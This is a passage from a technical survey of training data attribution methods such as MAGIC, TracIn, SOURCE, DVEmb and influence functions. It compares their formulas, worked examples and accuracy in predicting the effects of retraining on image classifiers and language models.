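Chen and colleagues reduce this number by using the linearity of differentiation. The scores form a table with one row for each query and one column for each training item. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of their rows. Chen and colleagues compute a limited number of these sums, then estimate each row as the mixture of them closest to it. Finding that mixture also requires one forward pass through training for each sum.

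Their two methods choose the combinations differently. MAGE is designed to reproduce the table as a whole, so it chooses the combinations in which the query gradients are largest. SPELL is designed for a high average LDS, which weights every query equally, so it first divides each query by the estimated size of its scores.

The table below gives their results for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The error is the distance between the estimated and exact tables, divided by the size of the exact table.

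| Method | Backward passes | Images: error | Images: LDS | Stories: error | Stories: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes thus cuts the LDS by about half, even with the better method. MAGE can have both a small error and a low LDS because a few queries dominate the table. In a larger test with 1,000 images as queries, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the table's total squared size. MAGE reproduced that quarter almost exactly but did poorly on the quarter with the smallest scores, where its LDS was 0.35 with 500 passes, against 0.59 for SPELL. The exact scores reached an LDS of 0.88 on this smallest quarter, so those queries could be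 predicted. Whether using fewer passes is worthwhile depends on whether the user cares about a few large effects or about every query.

### When the derivative is infinite or useless

REPLAY can compute the derivative of an ordinary training run, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivative was often infinite and generally didn't help improve the training setup.

One cause is the square root in Adam. The optimizer divides by √v, and the slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. A parameter has v = 0 if its gradient has always been zero, as happens with the parameters that represent a token that hasn't yet appeared in the data. The usual small constant ε doesn't help, because Adam adds it after taking the root. Adding another constant inside the root, √(v + ε_root), keeps the slope finite. With ε_root = 10⁻⁶, the slope is at most 500.

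A finite derivative can still be useless if it changes too quickly. Suppose that lowering a document's weight by 0.001 raises the query and lowering it by 0.002 reduces it again. The derivative at a weight of 1 then gives no information about what happens at a weight of 0. Mathematicians call a function β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For such a function, the linear prediction for a change d in the weights has an error of at most

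β‖d‖²/2

Removing m items makes ‖d‖² equal to m, so the bound grows with the number of items removed. In the two-step run with b's weight fixed at 1, β for a's weight is 0.0625. The bound for removing a is therefore 0.031, which equals the error found above.

Nobody can compute β for a deep network, since that would require checking every possible change. Engstrom and colleagues therefore defined *metasmoothness*, which takes only three training runs. For weights w, a direction v and a small step h,

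S = |f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h²

This measures how much the slope changes between the first half of a small move and the second half. A low value means training responds smoothly to the change. A second version, based on the parameters, compares training recipes without choosing a query. It measures whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the second model to the third as it did from the first to the second, and gives more weight to parameters that move further. This score runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning smoother training.

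On this measure, standard recipes for ResNet-9 were not smooth. Several changes helped there or in other experiments:

- adding ε_root to Adam
- placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the minibatch, before the network's nonlinear functions instead of after them
- averaging neighbouring values in an image network instead of taking their maximum, which can switch abruptly from one pixel to another
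- widening the network
- scaling down the output of the last layer, in one experiment by a factor of ten
- testing several batch sizes and learning rates, since learning rates that were much too high or too low made training less smooth.

Ilyas and Engstrom describe a simpler workaround. They train for a few hundred steps as usual, treat the resulting model as the starting point, and compute attribution scores only for the training that follows. The scores therefore leave out the effects of all the data used before that point.

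The smoothest recipes in the ResNet-9 experiments were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The larger problem is that the scores describe a model trained with the modified recipe. A developer can adopt these changes before training, but they don't help explain a model already trained in the usual way. Some effects do carry over to conventionally trained models. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images to damage a smoothly trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The same images reduced a conventionally trained classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

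### A pretraining run of 30,518 steps

The experiments so far involved fine-tuning or fairly short runs on images. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test set was 200 add-then-multiply problems, and the query was the loss on their answers.

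For the 86-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues ran the backward pass through all 30,518 steps. The sensitivity u grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. This rate is small, but it compounds. The 32-bit format that computers commonly use for such calculations can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 0.45% per step, a number that starts at 1 passes that limit after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.0045) ≈ 19,800 steps

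Over the full run it would reach about 10⁵⁹. Because the backward pass starts at the end of training, the scores for the earliest data overflow first. By this estimate, about a third of the run would have no usable scores. In practice, 44.7% of text blocks had infinite or undefined scores.

A number format with a wider range would avoid the overflow but probably wouldn't make the scores useful. If a slight change early in training really had an effect 10⁵⁹ times larger at the end, the derivative would be accurate only for extremely small changes in the data weights, far smaller than removing a whole document.

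Lee and colleagues instead clipped u during the backward pass, limiting its size, and left the training unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but they did not predict the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure is based on only 12 retrained models, so a 95% confidence interval for the first seed is roughly −0.4 to 0.7. This excludes the near-perfect accuracy of the shorter experiments but not a moderate correlation.

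They also tried larger values of ε_root, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The models trained with these values solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 for the ordinary recipe. It remains open whether some other optimizer or treatment of the backward pass can give stable scores over a full run.

### Short windows

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, continued training from each for 100 steps on new data, and applied attribution only to those steps. They retrained each stretch 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the text blocks each time.

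| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Following the training steps mattered even over such short distances. On six windows, Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method that compares the gradients of the query and the training block at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models.

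These windows are new continuations of training, with minibatches eight times as large as in the original run and a different learning rate schedule. The method's accuracy on them therefore doesn't show that it would correctly attribute 100 steps of the original run.

### Why some runs work and others fail

Length explains part of the difference. The table below lists the runs by the number of steps in the backward pass.

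| Run | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 152-million-parameter model, windows | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86-million-parameter model, windows | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86-million-parameter model, window | 200 | 0.28 |
| Story model, fine-tuning | 256 | 0.995 |
| 86-million-parameter model, window | 400 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 86-million-parameter model, full run, clipped | 30,518 | 0.17–0.22 |

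(The 86-million-parameter windows in the table all used minibatches of 256 blocks.)

Some earlier successes with larger models also involved differentiating through few steps. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose training data for a model of images and text that trained for 3,125 steps, but they placed the adjustable data weights at step 2,800, so the derivative had to pass through only the last 325 steps. For Gemma-2B, they placed the data weights 150 steps from the end.

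The learning rate matters too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the error from replacing the effect of a removal with a first-order estimate in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. Each update adds some error, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over training. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between their scores and the results of retraining was 0.84 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.73 at 10⁻⁴. For a small image network, it fell from 0.79 at 10⁻⁵ to 0.09 at 10⁻³. They tested their own method, which accounts for the optimizer but uses an approximation of the Hessian, so the figures don't apply directly to MAGIC. But the pattern does fit the story model, whose peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a fortieth of the rate in Lee and colleagues' windows.

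The training recipes also differed in smoothness. Ilyas and Engstrom chose setups that respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, and a fine-tuning run starts from a model that is already past the unstable early phase of training. Lee and colleagues trained from scratch, and the damping values they tried either failed to keep the full backward pass stable or stopped the model from learning.

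None of this explains the whole pattern. The ResNet-9 run of 2,000 steps was also trained from scratch, yet its scores were far better than those of the 400-step window. Overflow can't explain the difference, because growth of 0.45% per step is only a factor of six over 400 steps. The two experiments differ in architecture, optimizer and task, and no experiment has separated their effects.

Even within Lee and colleagues' study, the effect of window length is uncertain. They gave most windows a fixed amount of data, so smaller minibatches meant more steps. The LDS was 0.08 with 64 blocks per minibatch and 0.97 to 0.99 with 512. But at the 86-million-parameter scale, the windows with 512 blocks lasted only 25 steps. Larger minibatches also don't always raise the LDS. At 100 steps, one window with 128 blocks scored 0.854 and another with 256 scored 0.570. The dip to 0.863 when the larger model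 began to solve the test problems is also unexplained.

A good result on one run is therefore weak evidence about another. Someone who wants to rely on MAGIC scores has to check them by retraining on the same kind of run, with the same length and settings.

### Scores for one run only

Even accurate scores may apply only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues trained on the same text blocks in four windows that differed only in minibatch size, optimizer or damping. The resulting scores had rank correlations between −0.01 and +0.09. Scores from different seeds had correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the most influential 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

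This is not a problem for a question about one particular model, since within their own window the scores predicted the results of retraining well. But it makes the ranking from a single run nearly useless to a developer choosing data for a future model. Averaging over seeds should help. If the scores from any two seeds have a correlation of 0.05, the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements implies that averages over 19 seeds would have a correlation of about 0.5 with averages over another 19. At 3 to 5 trainings per seed, each set of 19 would take the equivalent of 57 to 95 trainings.

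Patterns for whole kinds of data were more stable. Across seeds and settings, worked examples and separate facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average scores were close to zero, so neither kind was especially helpful on average, although some individual blocks had large effects in either direction.

To measure that directly, Lee and colleagues resumed training from the checkpoint at which the model first solved some of the problems, leaving out one kind of data. They ran each continuation for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds. The table compares the results with the tail shares from the 100-step window at the same checkpoint, where 1 is the value expected by chance.

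| Data removed | Share of most helpful blocks | Share of most harmful blocks | Problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Separate facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |

The four kinds of arithmetic data rank in the same order on both measures, but with only four categories this would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also share the test's format, so removing them may have taken away practice in the expected answer format as well as in arithmetic. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal also raised the proportion of arithmetic in the remaining data.

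A short window also can't account for what the model learned before the window began. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC's scores for windows within the arithmetic phase were almost perfectly accurate in both models, with an LDS above 0.99. But the difference between the two models came from the pretraining data, which those scores didn't cover.

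## Using checkpoints or segments of the run

Several methods give up some of the accuracy of exact differentiation to save storage or computation. They differ mainly in how they treat the training that follows the step where an item was used. The simplest methods leave this later training out, while others approximate it with averages over long stretches or with a curvature matrix that is easier to compute.

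### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines an item's ideal influence as the total fall in the query loss during the steps that used it. In the two-step run, the step on a lowers the query loss from 2 to 1.125, so a's ideal influence is 0.875. The step on b lowers it from 1.125 to 0.031, so b's is 1.094. The two influences add up to the total fall of 1.969.

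This definition only works if each step uses a single item, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that training this way would be far too slow. With a minibatch, the fall in loss doesn't show how much each item contributed. Garima and colleagues therefore use a first-order estimate of the fall, which splits into one term per item. With ∇φ for the gradient of the query, the score is

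TracIn(i) = Σ ηₜ ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the steps t that used item i

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the item's loss also lowers the query's loss. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, these estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step.

The formula still needs the parameters from every step. The practical version, TracInCP, evaluates both gradients at a few saved checkpoints:

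TracInCP(i) = Σ ηₖ ∇φ(θₖ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ), summed over the checkpoints k

It needs only those checkpoints and their learning rates. It doesn't use the data order, so it can even score items that were never in the training data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. In the digit experiment, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores more closely than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss flattens. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

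In the two-step run, a's gradient at θ = 0 is −1 and the query's is −2, so a's TracIn score is 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = +1.0. The true removal effect is +0.094. TracIn doesn't account for b's later step, which is longer when a is missing and so partly compensates for its removal. With only the final checkpoint, the score is −0.094, because at θ = 1.75 another step on a would move θ back towards 1.

Garima and colleagues state that TracIn scores explain how the loss changed during training and don't predict what would happen if an item were removed and the model retrained. They consider this an advantage when a dataset contains near-copies, which leave-one-out undervalues. That is a reasonable argument about how to share credit among training items.

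The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10 after 10% of the labels had been changed. When images were ranked by their influence on their own loss, the first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method. A method can do well on this test without accurately estimating the effect of removing an image, because an image's TracIn score for its own loss is a sum of squared gradient lengths, and a wrong label tends to produce a large gradient.

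### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives almost the same formula from the Shapley value. At each step, the method starts from the parameters the real run had reached and considers how the query loss would change if only some of the minibatch's items were used. It computes each item's Shapley value for that step and adds up the values over the run.

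A first-order estimate of the loss change has no interactions between items, so each item's Shapley value is simply its TracIn term with the sign reversed. (Negative values are helpful here, because they represent a fall in loss.) A second-order estimate adds a term for the rest of the minibatch:

valueᵢ = −η ∇φ · gᵢ + (η²/2) gᵢᵀ H_φ Σ gⱼ

Here gᵢ is item i's gradient, H_φ is the Hessian of the query loss, and the sum covers every item in the minibatch. If the other items push the model in the same direction as item i, the second term usually reduces i's credit. Copies of an item in the same minibatch therefore share credit. During GPT-2 training, the first-order estimate was generally within 10% of the actual loss change at a step, and the second-order estimate was within 4%.

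The method is fast because of how neural network layers work. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, an item's gradient depends on just two vectors: the input x and the derivative d of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two items' gradients is

g₁ · g₂ = (x₁ · x₂)(d₁ · d₂)

Ordinary training already computes x and d. (For text, the formula has a similar term for each pair of tokens.) If the query goes through the same backward pass as the minibatch, the program gets every dot product without building a separate gradient for each item. First-order scoring takes almost no extra time, and second-order scoring makes training take about twice as long. The method needs no checkpoints, but the developer must choose the query before training starts.

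Despite its name, the method doesn't estimate the Shapley value from retraining. In the two-step run, its second-order scores, with their signs reversed, are 0.875 for *a* and 1.094 for *b*. Retraining on every subset gave 0.48 and 1.48. Both pairs sum to about 1.97, but the in-run scores credit *a* with progress that *b* would have made without it.

The scores can still help developers clean a dataset. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and found that about 16% of the texts had negative contributions. A model trained without the texts that scored as harmful reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

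In another experiment, the query was a new story similar in topic to a Wikipedia passage in the training data but worded differently. The passage ranked around 142nd out of roughly 320,000 training texts, while the word-matching formula BM25 ranked it around 20,900th. The researchers argue that copyright owners may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. However, they didn't retrain the model without the passage, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needed it.

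### SOURCE: averages over segments

Predicting the effect of removing a training item requires accounting for the training that followed it. Under SGD, each later step multiplies the item's effect on the parameters by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that replaces these different factors with a few averages. SOURCE divides training into segments. Within each segment, it uses one average each for the learning rate, the Hessian and the item's gradient, and assumes that variations at different steps are independent.

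Suppose a segment has K steps. Any effect present at its start passes through K identical factors:

S = (I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH)

The item also has new effects during the segment. If the dataset has N items and SGD averages the gradients in each minibatch, the item contributes ηg/N per step on average. A contribution made j steps before the last one passes through j factors. Adding up the contributions gives a geometric series:

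r = (1/N) Σ η(I − ηH)ʲ g ≈ (1/N)(I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g, with j running from 0 to K − 1

For three segments, the estimated change in the final parameters after removing the item is

r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁

The effect from the first segment passes through the two later segments, and the effect from the second passes through the third. The item's score is the dot product of the total effect from all segments with the query's gradient at the end of training.

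How these formulas behave depends on the curvature σ, which differs between directions in parameter space. The table shows one segment with η = 0.1 and K = 100, leaving out the factor 1/N.

| Curvature σ | Earlier effect that remains | Multiplier for g in SOURCE | Influence function, no damping: 1/σ | With damping: 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
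| 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

Training quickly erases earlier effects in parameter directions where the loss has high curvature. In low-curvature directions the effects last, but the parameters also haven't had time to move far. An undamped influence function is calculated as if training had converged, so it greatly overstates effects in these low-curvature directions. Adding a damping constant λ to the curvature largely corrects this. SOURCE with one segment is close to a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), so the right amount of damping, which practitioners otherwise have to choose by hand, depends on the learning rate η and the number of training steps K.

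SOURCE needs a few checkpoints, the learning rates and number of steps in each segment, and an estimate of the curvature at each checkpoint. Bae and colleagues estimate the curvature with an approximate Gauss-Newton matrix. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature estimate. A faster version averages the parameters within each of three segments and takes about three times as much computation as the influence function.

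The method drops the order of items within a segment. In the two-step run, order alone determined whether a helped or did harm.

### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues tested several methods on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They trained a small network on about a tenth of the dataset, then retrained it on 100 random halves of that data. The table gives the LDS when the scores came from one trained model and when the researchers averaged them over ten. (For TRAK, a gradient-based method that uses the final model, the ten models had each trained on half the data.)

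| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra stores the parameters from every step but treats the Hessian as zero, so in its estimates an item's effect on the parameters never fades or grows. It did slightly worse than TracInCP did with six checkpoints, so saving more of the run is not enough if the method leaves out the curvature.

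SOURCE was also the best method on every other task except CIFAR-10 with scores averaged over ten models. The tasks it did best on included fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Even on the CIFAR-10 task, removing the images that SOURCE rated most helpful to a prediction was more effective at making retrained models get that prediction wrong than removing the other methods' top-rated images. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single item, where noise between runs is large compared with that effect.

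SOURCE should help most when training stops early or has several stages. To test early stopping, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three passes. Influence functions now did worse than TracInCP, while SOURCE still did best. In linear models, the gap between SOURCE and influence functions shrank as training continued, as the formula predicts.

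To test multi-stage training, the researchers trained a network first on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing images from the first stage would affect query digits from the second. With one segment per stage, the SOURCE estimate is S₂r₁, the effect from the first stage after it passes through the second. Influence functions cannot represent the two stages, so the researchers pooled the data for them. SOURCE had the highest LDS. It also performed best when a network was trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings.

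The largest of these models had about 120 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large language model is pretraining, which would make segment averages inaccurate. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

### SGD-influence and DVEmb: keeping every step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, follow each step instead of averaging. If step s used item i, their SGD-influence estimate is

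Δ({i}) ≈ ηₛ ∇φ(θ_T) · Π(I − ηₜHₜ) ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ)

The product Π runs over all the later steps, with the latest on the left. The method saves the parameters, learning rate and list of minibatch items at every step, then works backwards. For a model trained with SGD, MAGIC computes the same derivative, but it needs less storage and also handles other optimizers.

The two-step run shows what each part of the formula adds:

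| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, every step | +1.0 | +1.875 |
| TracInCP, final checkpoint only | −0.094 | +0.156 |
| Hydra | +0.125 | +0.3125 |
| SGD-influence | +0.0625 | +0.3125 |
| True removal effect | +0.094 | +1.094 |

Hydra accounts for the progress made after an item's step by using the query's gradient at the end of training. SGD-influence also includes the factor of 0.5 by which the step on b shrinks a's effect. Its remaining error comes from its linear estimate of the query.

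A backward pass answers only one query. Wang and colleagues reorganised the formula so that most of the work doesn't depend on the query. For each training item, their method, DVEmb (short for data value embedding), stores the vector

eᵢ = ηₛ Π(I − ηₜHₜ) ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ)

This vector estimates how removing the item would change the final parameters. The score is the dot product of this vector and the query's gradient, so scoring a new query takes very little computation.

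Computing one such vector per document would normally be impractical. Wang and colleagues make it feasible by replacing each Hessian with a sum of products of the items' own gradients, a form of Gauss-Newton approximation. The vectors then follow from one another, starting with the last step:

eᵢ = ηₛgᵢ − ηₛ Σ (gⱼ · gᵢ) eⱼ, summed over all items j used in later steps

An item's effect therefore shrinks when later items have similar gradients. An early document about quantum computing affects the final model less if many later documents cover the same subject.

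DVEmb also compresses the gradients with random projections and ignores interactions between layers. In a test with Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, it computed and stored vectors for 668 training items per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, an efficient influence-function method. Each used about 170 GB of storage. But DVEmb had already collected its gradients during training, which a developer has to plan for, whereas LoGra can start from a finished model.

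The Gauss-Newton substitute can approximate curvature poorly when steps are large. In the two-step run, b's squared gradient is 6.25, while the true curvature is 1, so DVEmb would score a at −0.27, which has the wrong sign. The substitute works better for the losses of classifiers and language models, and the learning rate of 0.5 magnifies the error here.

Wang and colleagues checked DVEmb by retraining a small digit classifier without individual items. DVEmb's scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects, while influence functions' scores had a very weak correlation. They then used DVEmb to study when data matters most in training Pythia-410M. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found that average influence was very high for a short period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. Early gradients were large enough for their effects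 to survive, while later data diluted the effects of items from the middle.

To test whether this pattern was useful, they trained the same model while selecting batches whose gradients resembled those of a validation set. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting throughout, and took less than a fifth of the computation. This supports using the pattern to choose data, but doesn't show that individual scores were accurate.

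Theory gives limited reassurance about long runs. Hara and colleagues proved an error bound for deep networks, but the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when the learning rate shrinks for longer runs. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run under a similar learning rate schedule, but it relies on assumptions that simplify real training.

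### Three sources of error

DVEmb and In-Run Data Shapley both use formulas for SGD as a stand-in for Adam or its variants, which developers usually use to train language models. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method doesn't extend directly to Adam. Deng and colleagues measured how much the mismatch between SGD and Adam matters, using DVEmb's algorithm as their version of SGD-influence.

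They divide the errors of these methods into three kinds:

- **Configuration error** arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The data order and learning rates are easy to copy from a training log, but the optimizer requires a new derivation.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations in the method, especially the use of a first-order estimate.
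- **System error** comes from the rounding differences that also affect retraining, and was small in their experiments.

Their corrected method, AdamW-influence, is for AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Removing an item changes Adam's two running averages as well as the parameters. Let r, ṁ and v̇ be the rates at which the parameters, m and v change as the item's weight falls. At each later step, the averages change by

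ṁ ← β₁ṁ + (1 − β₁)Hr  and  v̇ ← β₂v̇ + 2(1 − β₂)g(Hr)

where the product of g and Hr is taken separately for each parameter. Apart from Adam's correction for the first steps, the parameters then follow

r ← (1 − ηλ)r − η[ṁ/(√v + ε) − m v̇/(2√v(√v + ε)²)]

Here λ is the rate of shrinkage, not the damping constant. The term with ṁ carries the effect of a missing gradient into later steps. The term with v̇ accounts for the change in the size of Adam's steps, which the SGD formula leaves out.

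Tracking three quantities instead of one roughly triples the computation and working memory. Random projections don't work here because they mix parameters that Adam scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters and, for language models, average the scores from ten subsets.

### What correcting the optimizer achieves

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with the results of removing individual items from models trained with AdamW. The table gives rank correlations.

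| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For both language models, the correction raised the correlation by about 75% to 100%. When the digit classifier was trained with SGD instead, the ranking reversed. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

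The runs were short. GPT-2 trained for 48 steps, making three passes over 512 blocks of text in batches of 32, and Llama trained for 64 steps. Even in runs this short, the corrected scores were only weakly related to the true effects at Llama's higher learning rate.

Most of the remaining error was the accumulated first-order error described in the previous section. In two small image networks, scores for items used near the end of training ranked the items in a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Scores for items used earlier were less accurate, especially at high learning rates.

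Results for GPT-2 fit this pattern. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.672 with 512 blocks of 256 tokens to 0.327 with 1,024 blocks, which doubled the number of steps to 96. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. The longer runs also used more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, pretraining runs have hundreds of thousands of steps, so these accuracies may not carry over to them.

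### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each item from quantities available during the original run. For parameter j, the error added at step t is roughly proportional to

ηₜ [ ‖rₜ‖²/√vⱼ + (Hₜrₜ)ⱼ²/vⱼ ]

Adding these errors over the steps gives an estimate of the item's total error. This requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step. Both terms contain the square of the estimated effect, so doubling an item's effect on the parameters roughly quadruples the error. The scores of items with the largest estimated effects may therefore most need checking.

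In four experiments, each covering 4,992 training items, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore identify the less reliable scores within a run, at least for small digit classifiers like these. The estimate concerns errors in the parameters, so it doesn't directly provide a margin of error for the query.

### How many steps to look ahead

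A developer selecting data during training can limit the error by predicting only a short way ahead. Deng and colleagues score each candidate item by its estimated effect on the validation loss K steps after the model's update on that item, then train on the best candidates. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate effect, as in TracIn. With a larger K, the score includes more of the later compensation but also more accumulated error.

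In the digit classifier, the best K depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Best K among 2, 5, 10 and 25 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 |

Since 25 was the longest horizon tested, the best value at the lowest learning rate could be higher still.

The experiments with Llama 3.2-1B used K = 2. In one, the model was fine-tuned on half of the candidate items and evaluated by its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on a question-answering test. Selecting data during training gave 1.886 with the AdamW formula and 2.029 with the SGD formula. Scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining on the best half gave 1.957 with the AdamW formula and 2.152 with TracIn. The shorter horizon may not fully explain the advantage of selecting during training, because those scores also adapt to what the model has already learned.

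K therefore has to be tuned together with the learning rate. Someone explaining a finished model can't choose K, because if the model was trained on a document 100,000 steps before the end, the estimate has to cover all 100,000 steps.

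## Using only the finished model

Someone who has only a model's final parameters and its training data can use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing training examples. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for models such as linear regression, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017.

### From a zero gradient to a formula

With data weights w, the training loss is the weighted sum Σ wⱼℓⱼ(θ). Suppose training finds its lowest point, θ*. The gradient there is zero:

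Σ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ*) = 0

If the weight of item i changes slightly, the lowest point moves, and the gradient at the new point is again zero. The left side therefore has a derivative of zero with respect to wᵢ. That derivative has two parts. Changing the weight adds ∇ℓᵢ directly, and moving θ* changes the gradient by the Hessian H times the distance moved:

∇ℓᵢ(θ*) + H · dθ*/dwᵢ = 0,  so  dθ*/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

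Removing the item lowers its weight by 1, so the parameters should move by about H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Multiplying by the gradient of the query gives the estimated removal effect:

Δ({i}) ≈ ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

The item's gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would be pushed if the item were removed. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The query's gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the query.

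Because H is symmetric, a program can compute H⁻¹∇φ once for each query and then take one dot product per training item. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store or invert, so in practice the program approximates H⁻¹∇φ.

### Three assumptions

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, that training reaches it, and that removing the item is a small change. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but none of them holds for large neural networks.

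The many low points of a deep network's loss are often connected by directions in which the loss doesn't change. The Hessian H has an eigenvalue of zero along such a direction, so it has no inverse. Away from a minimum it can also have negative eigenvalues. Practitioners therefore add damping, which replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, and often replace H itself with the Gauss-Newton matrix. These changes make the formula computable, but they don't determine which low point a new training run would reach.

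Developers also rarely train to convergence. Language model training typically ends when the planned tokens run out, and developers of smaller models often stop early to avoid overfitting. The gradient at the final parameters is then not zero, so the derivation starts from a false equation.

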